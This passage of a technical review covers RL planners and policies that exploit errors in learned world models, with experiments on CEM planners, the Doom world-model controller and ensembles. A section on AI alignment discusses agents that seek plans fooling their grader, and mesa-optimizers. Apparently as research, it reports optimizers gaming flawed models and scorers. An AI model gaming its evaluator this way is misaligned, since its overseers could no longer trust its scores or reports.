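of simply staying in the same state. At the higher discount factor $\gamma'$, the value of every policy is then a constant multiple of its old value, so the same policy is still optimal. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the set grows to at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, unless the highest reward is available in every state.

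Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to any restricted set of policies $\Pi$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy of all, $\rho$ the best one in $\Pi$, and $\hat\rho$ the one in $\Pi$ with the highest predicted return. Their first theorem states that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\rho) \;\le\; \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\rho)}_{\text{cost of restriction}} + \underbrace{2\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big|}_{\text{model error}}.$$

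The proof splits the loss within the set into three parts:

$$J(\rho) - J(\hat\rho) = \big[J(\rho)-\hat J(\rho)\big] + \big[\hat J(\rho)-\hat J(\hat\rho)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\rho)-J(\hat\rho)\big].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive because $\hat\rho$ has the highest predicted return in the set. Each of the other two brackets is at most the largest error in the set. Adding policies to $\Pi$ never increases the return lost by restricting the choice to $\Pi$ and never reduces the model-error term, so a set of intermediate size may give the best guarantee.

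This guarantee doesn't always favor the smaller set. In the toy case with B scored at 3 in five states, the largest error in average return is 0.15, and every policy that picks B in all five has that error. One such policy is "always B", which is also one of the uniform policy's two options. The worst policy in the set determines the model-error term even if the optimizer never chooses it, so the bound on the loss is 0.3 for both the uniform policy and the planner. The uniform policy's actual loss is 0, and the planner's is 0.05.

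The number of policies matters more directly when the errors are random. If the agent knows the rewards and estimates the transitions from $n$ samples of each state and action, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the model-error term is at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Jiang and colleagues proved this for the sets that the discount factor defines, and Arumugam and colleagues point out that the proof works for any set.

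The number of policies appears inside a logarithm under a square root, so it has little effect on the error term. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies. If the states are sorted into four fixed groups and a policy must take the same action throughout each group, only 16 policies are possible. At 95% confidence, this reduces the fraction inside the logarithm from 819,200 to 12,800 but shrinks the error term by only about 17%. Collecting 44% more data would shrink it just as much. With only one policy, the term would still be 70% of its original size.

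The planning horizon affects the bound much more. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ from 10,000 to 100. When Arumugam and colleagues counted the optimal policies in randomly generated 10-state problems, the curve they fitted rose from 1 policy at a discount factor of 0 to only about 20 at 0.99, which raises the square root in the bound by about a fifth. So most of the reduction in the bound from a shorter horizon comes from $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, not from having fewer policies. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) explain the benefit more simply, saying that errors accumulate along a planned trajectory, so a shorter trajectory accumulates less error. This explanation applies equally to a planner and to a policy trained in the same model.

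The bound is also very loose. At a discount factor of 0.99 and with rewards of at most 1, no return can exceed 100, but the error term for all 1,024 policies falls below 100 only when the agent has more than about 270,000 samples of each state and action. In experiments, restriction helps with far less data. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99, and estimated models from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten random actions each. The loss was U-shaped in the discount factor used for planning. The best discount factor rose with the amount of data but on average stayed well below 0.99. Khetarpal and colleagues reproduced the U-shape. When they improved the estimated model by mixing in the average true model of a family of related problems, the loss fell and a longer horizon, which restricts the agent less, became best.

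A planner's horizon can also be restricted. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a tree search that samples trajectories from the current state before each action, on the RockSample benchmark. The simulator was accurate, so the errors came from the limited number of samples. An intermediate search depth gave the highest reward at each of 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 trajectories per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories.

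Arumugam and colleagues restricted planning in another way, by assuming that the agent takes a random action with some probability $\varepsilon$ at every step. A noisy policy is harder to tailor to the model's errors. In the random 10-state problems, an intermediate $\varepsilon$ performed best, and the best $\varepsilon$ fell as data increased. They suggest that the noise may shorten the effective horizon by making distant states less predictable. Engineers can apply either restriction without training a policy network, so these results support restricting an optimizer but don't show that it should be amortized.

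### Policy networks of different sizes

Arumugam and colleagues also tested trained policies directly in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires three thrusters to land a spacecraft gently. They recorded 40,000 episodes of 200 steps from an agent learning the task, then used them to train a model, a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Inside this model, they trained policies with REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. They varied the size of the policy network's single hidden layer from 1 to 2,000 units and averaged the results over 40 runs.

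Larger networks earned more reward in the model, but their performance in the real environment (the original simulation) declined beyond about 250 units. The largest policies had learned behavior that earned reward in the model but not in the environment. This is good evidence that capacity affects exploitation, and it shows that training a policy in advance doesn't prevent exploitation.

The experiment included no decision-time planner, so even the 2,000-unit policy may have exploited the model less than a planner would have. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of how finely a policy can distinguish states. Wider networks are often easier to train, so some of the decline may have come from optimizing the same flawed score more successfully. The formula for sampling error is also of little use here, because the model had up to 8 million transitions to learn from, and its remaining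 errors probably came from its small size and from maneuvers that the recorded agent seldom tried.

A policy network with 250 hidden units has only about 3,000 weights in this task. Many current policies are far larger, so their size may force them to share little behavior across states. But the threshold of 250 is specific to this task and model, and a harder task would presumably require a larger network to fit the model's errors.

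### The argument in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have made a similar argument about far more capable agents. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge (2022) contrasts amortized optimizers with direct optimizers, which compute the best response to each new situation, as a decision-time planner does. With enough computation, a direct optimizer's behavior can diverge arbitrarily from its past behavior. An amortized optimizer's behavior in a new situation depends on how its network generalizes, and Millidge expects it to stay close to earlier behavior.

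According to Millidge, a direct optimizer with unlimited computation would find the highest-scoring solution, while an amortized optimizer would reproduce the distribution of solutions in its training data as accurately as the data allow. If dangerous solutions have almost no probability in that distribution, more computation should make an amortized optimizer safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes wrongly.

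This limit applies to a network that imitates a given set of solutions. A network trained in imagination maximizes predicted return, as a planner does. Millidge counts both as amortized, since policy-gradient methods also store their results in a network. But in the toy case, the five scores of 30 don't affect the uniform policy that imitates the planner, while the uniform policy that maximizes predicted return chooses B in every state. The safety argument is therefore much stronger for imitating good behavior than for training against a flawed model.

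In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker (2022) criticize designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If the actor's only goal is a high score, it has reason to look for plans that fool the grader. They compare two ways a mother might raise a child to work hard at school. A child who cares only about the mother's evaluation behaves well at first, but on becoming more intelligent finds ways to get a high evaluation without doing the work. A child who cares about the work itself has no reason to look for such ways.

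Turner and Baker also criticize agents that score every possible plan and choose the best, because this fully exposes them to the optimizer's curse. The number of plans grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and Turner and Baker expect some plans to fool any simple evaluation procedure that people could write down. They consider the curse tolerable when there are few options, as when someone compares three research projects.

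Turner and Baker's criticism applies to how a trained agent makes decisions, and they explicitly exempt the use of a grader during training. Their criticism therefore doesn't cover an actor trained in imagination, which doesn't consult a score when it acts. But the actor can still learn faulty behavior from a faulty grader during training. Removing its access to the model afterward only stops it from finding new errors.

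One commenter objected that people will want the benefits of planning, so researchers will have to find a way to make it safe. Turner replied that agents don't need to avoid planning altogether. He thinks the trouble comes from particular design choices, such as making the grader's output the goal, which require a grader that no plan can fool.

### Objections to the alignment version

A commenter on Millidge's post observed that developers of a reinforcement-learning agent would use extra computation mostly to gather more experience, not to fit a fixed dataset more closely. With enough exploration, the training data would include the same unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer finds, and the network would learn them. Removing them could be as hard as keeping them out of a planner's search.

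This objection doesn't refute Millidge's claim, because the claim is conditional on what the data contain. Millidge writes that dataset design matters as well as reward design. Developers can also examine a dataset before deployment, whereas a planner makes its choice only when the agent faces the situation. But when the training data come from a flawed model, the faulty solutions are the ones with the highest predicted returns. Developers who filter by those returns would keep the faulty solutions, so they need a check that doesn't rely on the model.

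A trained network might search internally. Alignment researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and a commenter on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a 2023 summary of Millidge's post, pointed out that the definition of a direct optimizer sounds almost identical. If training can produce a direct optimizer, the label "amortized" is little help in predicting how a network will behave. Millidge acknowledges this possibility but argued in 2022 that internal search was hard to achieve in the networks of the time, which computed each output in a fixed number of steps and had no natural way to branch and backtrack.

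Some readers thought this overconfident, since nobody knows the minimum machinery a search needs, and networks without loops can compute a very wide range of functions. A language model also reads back each word it writes, which lets it work through a problem over many passes. Developers can also build the search outside the network, as in AutoGPT, a program that calls a language model repeatedly to plan and carry out a task. Another reader replied that goal-directed behavior is weak evidence of internal search, because training can also produce rules of thumb that reach the goal without searching.

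The objection matters less for the robot's actor than for a large language model. To exploit the learned model anew at each decision, the actor would have to run a search internally and contain a copy of the model's flawed predictions. A small network that maps a position to a push has little capacity for either.

A training run may also apply more total optimization than any single search. Suppose a model error gives an odd sequence of pushes a high predicted return in every state, and one random sequence in a million contains it. A planner that draws 9,000 sequences per decision, without refitting, finds it in fewer than 1% of decisions. A training run with ten million imagined trips finds it about ten times if it samples as broadly. Each time, training makes the sequence more likely, so the finished policy may use it in every state.

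But training spreads its effort over many states. If the ten million trips start from a million different situations, each situation gets ten trips, compared with the planner's 9,000. Training will probably miss an error that occurs in only one of those situations, and even if it finds the error, the weight changes needed to exploit it must not worsen performance too much in other situations. So training can be more dangerous than planning when a model's errors are shared across states but hard to find, even though it is safer when they are confined to single states.

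## Experiments that give a planner more search

In theory, searching longer leads a planner to select plans with larger model errors, but whether this matters in practice depends on the errors real models make. A direct test is to interrupt a planner at intervals and execute its current plan. If true performance falls while predicted performance keeps improving, the planner is exploiting its model. Several groups have run this experiment or a close variant. None also trained a policy in the same model, so their results show how exploitation grows with search but not whether a policy would have exploited the model less.

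### Executing the plan after every iteration

Tian and colleagues used CEM, with its usual budget of 30 iterations, to plan with world models that other groups had released. After each iteration, they executed the current plan (the mean of CEM's Gaussian) from the same starting state without replanning, and compared its predicted cost with its true cost. The predicted cost is the distance, in the model's feature space, between the goal image and the final state that the model predicts. The true cost is the same distance for the image that the simulator produces.

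On the Wall task with DINO-WM, the success rate over 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The declines were much smaller with LeWM, a world model whose image encoder and predictor were trained together. Success fell from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another task with two rooms and a door.

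Extra iterations did more harm than extra candidates. On Wall, tripling the candidates per iteration, to 27,000 in total, gave a success rate of 45%, while doubling the iterations, to 18,000 candidates in total, gave 28%. CEM builds each iteration on the last, so with more iterations it can probably follow an error further from the training data. The formula for the optimizer's curse depends only on the number of candidates, so it would predict more harm from tripling the candidates per iteration.

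To compare planners, Tian and colleagues take the problems that the plan solves after at least one iteration and define the adversarial rate as the fraction of these that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%. They measured 13 combinations of model, task and planner. One of the models was JEPA-WM, which uses the same pretrained image encoder as DINO-WM.

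| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved at some iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
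| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner lose between 14% and 68% of their solved problems, and the other six lose at most 8%. The rate depends on all three factors together. DINO-WM with CEM loses half of its solved problems on Wall but none on PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) or PointMaze (moving a ball through a maze). JEPA-WM with CEM loses 14% on Wall, and switching to MPPI more than doubles that rate.

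The adversarial rate overstates the damage somewhat. CEM solved 82% of the Wall problems at some iteration but never more than 56% at any one iteration, so many plans must have switched between success and failure during the search. The rate counts a plan as lost even if it reached the goal by luck at one iteration and missed it later. Tian and colleagues point out that the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful one in all 61 Wall problems where they could compare them. But CEM lowers the predicted cost as it searches, so this would probably also be true if the earlier success had been luck. The fall in the overall success rate is better evidence of harm. The rate fell by 17 percentage points on Wall, or 30% of its peak, and by 3 or 4 points on Cube and TwoRoom.

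### How errors come to dominate the choice

To see why the plans get worse, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so CEM was selecting mostly on model error.

This is the fraction of a predicted advantage that is real, $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, if the errors are independent of the true costs. On that assumption, the ratio of the variance of the errors ($\sigma^2$) to the variance of the true costs ($\tau^2$) rose from about 0.18 at iteration 10 to 1.3 at iteration 20. The search may have moved to action sequences that the model predicts less accurately. The candidates may also have become so similar that errors caused most of the remaining differences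 in their predicted costs.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, favor the similarity explanation. They executed candidates from the first and last rounds of short CEM searches and measured how far the model's top choice fell short of the best candidate, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best and 1 means choosing at random. On PointMaze with JEPA-WM, the score rose from 0.39 in the first round to 0.61 in the last.

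A model can rank recorded action sequences better than chance and still fail to rank those a planner finds by searching. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a model at 300 saved states of AntMaze, a simulated maze for a four-legged robot. At each state, they executed eight action sequences from recorded data and eight that a gradient-based planner had found in separate searches. The model picked the best recorded sequence 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. It picked the best of the planner's sequences 12% of the time, about the same as chance.

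### Why the model cannot recognize its bad plans

A planner could discard the plans that a model gets wrong if it could detect them. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration, comparing later plans that still worked with later plans that no longer did. They measured how well various scores separated the two groups, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

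These scores all come from the predicted trajectory, which CEM has optimized to end at the goal, so the prediction looks successful whether or not the plan will work. Scores based on the actions did a little better on Wall, at 0.61 and 0.63, because the failing plans contained unusually large actions, but these scores reached at most 0.56 on Cube.

On Wall, clipping every action to the range of the training data lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised final success from 39% to 52%. On TwoRoom, it lowered the adversarial rate from 7% to 1%, so the planner rarely failed a problem after solving it, but final success also fell from 77% to 70%. A policy could likewise have a low adversarial rate simply because it is a weak optimizer.

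### The mislabeled positions on Wall

Tian and colleagues traced the large actions on Wall to a mistake in the training data. Each record contains a camera frame and the agent's stored position. In the frames, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it underestimates by half how much an action changes the agent's position. Its validation loss looked normal, presumably because the validation data contain the same mistake. The adversarial plans exploit the error with actions that are too large.

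Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions lowered CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised its success rate from 39% to 82%. The improvement came from the corrected labels rather than the additional training. On a set of 50 problems, CEM succeeded 84% of the time after fine-tuning with corrected labels and 42% after the same fine-tuning with the original ones. So the most striking case of exploitation in the study came mostly from one data error. Tian and colleagues give no such explanation for the 47% adversarial rate on Reacher, where a two-joint arm reaches for a target.

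This kind of error also weakens the case for trained policies. The model misjudges movement by the same factor in every state, so averaging over states doesn't remove the error, just as it didn't in the toy case where the model overrated action B everywhere. Nobody has trained a policy in this model, but one trained in the uncorrected version might learn to push too hard throughout the two rooms. Many policy networks limit their outputs to a fixed range, which would rule out the most extreme pushes, but clipping the planner's actions still left a rate of 37%.

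Lower average error doesn't necessarily mean less exploitation. On TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues reduced LeWM's validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012 by recalculating some of its normalization statistics. The adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%, which could be noise, but there is no sign that the lower loss made the model harder to exploit.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues also devised a fix that doesn't require correct labels or retraining the world model. They trained a small inverse-dynamics network $g$ on consecutive encoded frames from the world model's own dataset to estimate the action that led from one state to the next. Their "round-trip check" tests whether $g$ can recover the planned actions from the plan's predicted states, as it should if those states are realistic.

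There is one complication. These world models predict only one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two states. Moving left and then right, for example, ends in the same place as moving right and then left. On TwoRoom, a network that saw the two states could predict the sum of the five actions almost perfectly, but it predicted the individual actions no better than their average would. The check therefore compares only the sums. For a plan of $H$ blocks, the mismatch is

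$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat z_t$ is a predicted state and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in block $t$. CEM then ranks candidates by

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a).$$

Here $\hat c$ is the predicted cost, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across the candidates in the current iteration, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ratio of standard deviations puts the mismatch on the same scale as the cost.

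The check can miss some bad plans, as long as it penalizes the best adversarial plan more than the best genuine one by a margin larger than the model's mistaken preference for the adversarial plan. On Wall, an oversized action should produce a mismatch because the predicted movement is too small for it.

With the check, CEM's final success rate rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, and its adversarial rate on Wall fell from 52% to 10%. At iteration 20, 80% of a difference in cost between candidates was still real with the check, compared with 44% without it. A more common remedy, penalizing plans on which several separately trained predictors disagree, achieved only 61% success on Wall. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time.

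The penalty did not help planners that rarely exploited model errors to begin with. Success fell from 67% to 52% on PushT with JEPA-WM and from 100% to 92% on PointMaze with DINO-WM, so the penalty apparently rejects some good plans too. A longer search may also find bad plans that the penalty misses. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of iterations on Wall, success with the penalty dropped from 76% to 65%.

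### Planners that follow the model's gradients

Before these experiments, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) compared planning to an adversarial attack on the model in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, and argued that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model. They trained a network on about half a million steps of a simulated chemical reactor, then used 10,000 gradient steps to optimize a 30-hour schedule for the reactor's three valves. In the simulator, the schedule produced results far from the model's predictions and broke the pressure limit.

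They also plotted predicted and true reward for plans on two standard control tasks. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart, predicted and true reward agreed. On Half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot with six motors, the predicted reward was too high, by much more for a gradient-based planner using the Adam optimizer than for CEM.

Boney and colleagues attributed the difference between the tasks to the number of action dimensions, but that can't fully explain it. Their penalty on unfamiliar trajectories improved planning on Half-cheetah. A follow-up paper, *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Boney, Kannala and Ilin, 2019), found no such gain on two robot-arm tasks, even though the arms have seven action dimensions.

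The penalty raised CEM's average return on Half-cheetah from 10,955 to 12,967. That gain is uncertain because the standard deviations are around 3,000 and the averages cover only three models and five episodes. The benefit is clearer for Adam, which failed completely without the penalty and averaged 12,796 with it.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast with DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. On 50 PointMaze problems, they measured the true distance to the goal minus the distance the model predicted. As the gradient-based planner ran, the predicted distance fell but the true distance did not, so the gap grew. CEM showed almost no gap, and they describe it as apparently more robust to model error. But Tian and colleagues found that CEM with DINO-WM lost none of its 50 solved problems on PointMaze and lost half on Wall,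 so the robustness doesn't extend to every task.

Agrawal and colleagues then tried two ways of retraining the model. In the first, they ran the gradient-based planner's plans in the simulator and added the outcomes to the training data. This should work if the planner fails because it visits states the model has never seen. Success on PointMaze rose from 68% to 88%, but it stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall, and the gap on PointMaze did not shrink. They trained for only one pass over the new data, so more rounds might have helped.

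The more successful method used adversarial training. For each recorded transition, the researchers looked for small changes to the state and action that would most increase the prediction error, then trained the model to predict the original next state from the changed inputs. This makes the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions. Success rose to 92% on PushT, 98% on PointMaze and 96% on Wall, and the gap narrowed. The researchers conclude that more data alone will not fix gradient-based planning and that a smooth cost surface is crucial. Smoothness may matter for trained policies too, because some methods for training in imagination also send gradients through the model.

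Liu and colleagues describe what happens at each gradient step. If the true cost is $C$ and the model underestimates it by $\epsilon$, the predicted cost is $C - \epsilon$, and the planner moves in the direction

$$-\nabla_a C + \nabla_a \epsilon.$$

One term lowers the true cost and the other increases the model's optimism. At 720 AntMaze states, the true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then barely changed, reaching 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The model's optimism nearly doubled over the full search, from 8.6 to 16.7. The later steps mostly wasted computation, but they did not make the plans much worse, as the later CEM iterations on Wall did.

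### Planning further ahead

A planner can also search more by planning further ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) introduces a world model with part of its state structured like physical position and momentum, and tests it on simulated control tasks. In one experiment, the paper keeps the trained model fixed and changes only the length of the action sequences that CEM plans.

| Task | Return planning 6 steps ahead | Best horizon and its return | Return planning 20 steps ahead |
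|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 steps: 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 steps: 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 steps: 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 steps: 150.6 | 126.0 |

*HaM-World* reports that planning 20 steps ahead instead of the usual 6 reduced the return on three of the four tasks, by 9% on Cheetah, 16% on Reacher and 86% on Finger, where a robot finger spins an object. The paper attributes these losses to prediction errors that compound over the longer rollout. Planning 20 steps ahead also took at least three times as long per decision.

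That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other causes. CEM had the same number of samples for a 20-step sequence as for a 6-step one, so it searched the longer sequences less thoroughly. Without the predicted returns of the 20-step plans, we can't tell how much of the loss came from exploitation and how much from failing to find good plans. The planner also started its searches from a learned policy's suggestions, which may have limited the loss.

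### When more search helps

In other experiments, a larger search improved results. Zhang and Li compared 5 rounds of 64 candidates with 30 rounds of 300, executing a single plan each time. With JEPA-WM, the larger search raised success from 12.5% to 67.4% on PushT and from 27.1% to 73.6% on Wall. With DINO-WM, success on Wall rose from 16.0% to 64.6%.

This DINO-WM result seems to conflict with the 39% that Tian and colleagues measured at the same budget. But Zhang and Li used a version of DINO-WM that JEPA-WM's developers had trained as a baseline, and its errors may differ. They also compared only two budgets, so they would have missed any peak in between.

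Jia and colleagues quadrupled the number of candidates per CEM round to test whether a larger search helps only when a planner's failures come from insufficient search. On PushT, where DINO-WM's failures were mostly search failures, successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, where the model's predicted costs for bad plans were too low, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM, successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

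They also kept the PushT task and planner fixed and made only the model worse, by storing its predictor's numbers at lower precision. At full precision, 22% of DINO-WM's failures on a set of development tasks were scoring failures, in which the model scored a bad plan as better than a known solution. This rose to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. This is good evidence that making the model worse can, by itself, shift the cause of a planner's failures from too little search to exploitation of the model's errors.

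The amount of search a planner needs varies widely. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) reports that planning with a world model called INTACT succeeded 96% of the time on PushT with either 8 or 30 CEM iterations. For LeWM on Reacher, the smallest budget that passed the paper's test was 80% of the full one. On the same pairing, Tian and colleagues' planner failed 47% of the problems it had previously solved when given more search. So a planner may need a long search for some problems even though the same search makes its plans fail on others.

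### What replanning hides

Published success rates usually come from agents that replan, and replanning can hide a lot of exploitation. On Wall, Tian and colleagues measured 88% success for CEM with MPC, compared with 39% for a single 30-iteration plan. Part of the difference arises because the MPC procedure released with the task stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate. The first 10-iteration plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second, made from where the first ended, solved about three-quarters of the rest. With the round-trip check, the first plan solved 66%, but the success rate after two plans was 89%, almost the same as without the check.

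Replanning helped less on Cube, where CEM's success rate rose only from 64% to 70%. In Zhang and Li's PointMaze experiments with JEPA-WM, replanning nearly eliminated the effect of a 28-fold difference in search budget. Without replanning, the success rate was 62% with the smaller budget and 77% with the larger one. With replanning, the rates were 90% and 91%.

Replanning works because each new search starts from the state the agent has reached rather than the one the model predicted. If the robot has failed to pass through the wall, its next plan starts beside the wall and may go through the door. But the planner may choose the same impossible push again, and some mistakes can't be undone. The drop in return on Finger with a 20-step horizon occurred even though the agent replanned after every action.

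Boney and colleagues argue that replanning can make exploitation of model errors worse. Each search usually continues from the previous plan, so an action that enters the plan 20 steps ahead goes through about 20 searches before the agent executes it. The planner therefore optimizes that action against the model with more search than it runs for a single decision.

A trained policy also observes the real state before every action, so comparing its success rate with the 39% for a single unrevised plan on Wall would unfairly favor the policy. A better test would be to train a policy inside the same frozen model, execute it at intervals during training, and give the planner equally frequent observations. On Wall, this would show whether the policy also learns to use oversized actions, and whether it does so more as training continues.

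## Experiments on policies trained inside learned models

Researchers have often run half of that test, comparing a policy's score in the learned model where it was trained with its score in the real environment, but not giving a planner the same model. As in the Lunar Lander experiment, some of the trained policies exploited their models. In the worst cases, a policy earned almost the maximum score in the model but did no better than random play in the real environment.

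### A Doom player that stopped the fireballs

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room in a scenario of the video game Doom. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. Using 10,000 recorded games of random play, they trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. They then trained the policy, a linear controller with only 1,088 weights, entirely inside the model, using an evolutionary algorithm that adjusted the weights to lengthen survival.

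In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some games, kept the monsters in the learned model from shooting at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. Moving does not have these effects in the real game. The controller received the prediction network's internal state as an input, and Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

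Limited capacity can reduce exploitation, as it did in Lunar Lander, but it didn't prevent it here. A controller with 1,088 weights has little capacity to learn a separate exploit for every situation. It probably didn't need to, because the same kind of movement could suppress fireballs in many states.

The prediction network outputs a distribution over next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the model samples from it. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

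| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy averages 210 in the game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures were no better than random play. Exploitation doesn't explain all of this failure. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never shoot, so almost any controller would score near the maximum, and training had no basis for preferring one over another. The overestimate of 277 points at a temperature of 1.00 may be a better guide to how much selection contributes, because the player can die in that version of the model.

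At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scores 174 points lower in the model than in the real game, because the added randomness makes the model harder. The randomness also makes it harder to find tricks that work only if the model responds in exactly one way. But scores in the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so identifying 1.15 as the best setting required tests in the real game.

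### Policies that overfit a single model

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, observed policies exploiting model errors during training. They used six simulated robots. In each round, they collected data from the true simulator (3,000 steps for most robots), retrained the model on all the data so far, and then trained the policy in the model until its predicted return stopped improving. With a single model on the Swimmer task, the predicted return rose during policy training in each round while the real return fell. Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in CEM's plans on Wall, but in Kurutach and Clavera's experiment the optimizer adjusted a policy network with two hidden layers of 32 units.

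Holding out some starting states to decide when to stop training helped only partly. The same model scores the policy on those states, and it tends to make the same mistakes there.

Kurutach and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of models on the same data, varying their initial weights and the order in which they saw the data. At every imagined step, a randomly chosen model predicted the next state, so the policy couldn't rely on a run of errors by one model. After every five updates, the researchers checked what share of the models predicted that the policy had improved. They ended the round soon after this share fell below 70%.

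Real performance improved as the ensemble grew from 1 model to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on Half-cheetah and on Ant, a four-legged robot. The way the models' predictions were combined also mattered. A policy trained on the mean or median of five models' predictions still overfit, and its real return on Half-cheetah fell in later rounds. A mean of five predictions is in effect one new deterministic model, which a policy can exploit like any other. The policy could also overfit when a single model was used for a whole episode.

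Even with the same model, training was less stable and produced worse policies when the researchers backpropagated through the model over many time steps than when they used it only as a simulator. Gradient-based planners had similar trouble on Half-cheetah. Some of the difference between the training methods is numerical, though, because gradients can vanish or explode over long rollouts even when the model is accurate.

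One result suggests that less exploitation is not always better. The researchers stopped each round of training according to the policy's real return, which they could measure in the simulator. This was not the best rule because it stopped training too early, so the agent explored less and collected worse data for the model. A policy that exploits an error goes where the model is wrong, and the next batch of data can correct the model there. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset doesn't get this benefit.

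### Short rollouts from real states

The ensemble makes errors harder to exploit. Another approach gives them less time to accumulate. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, first derived a bound on how much a model can overestimate a policy trained in it. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's error on data from the policy that collected them, and let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest difference between that policy's action probabilities and the new policy's, both measured as total variation distances. If rewards are at most $r_{\max}$, then

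$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

The change in policy counts twice as much as the model error in the first term because the proof separately compares the new policy's real and predicted returns with the old policy's real return, and each comparison adds an $\epsilon_\pi$.

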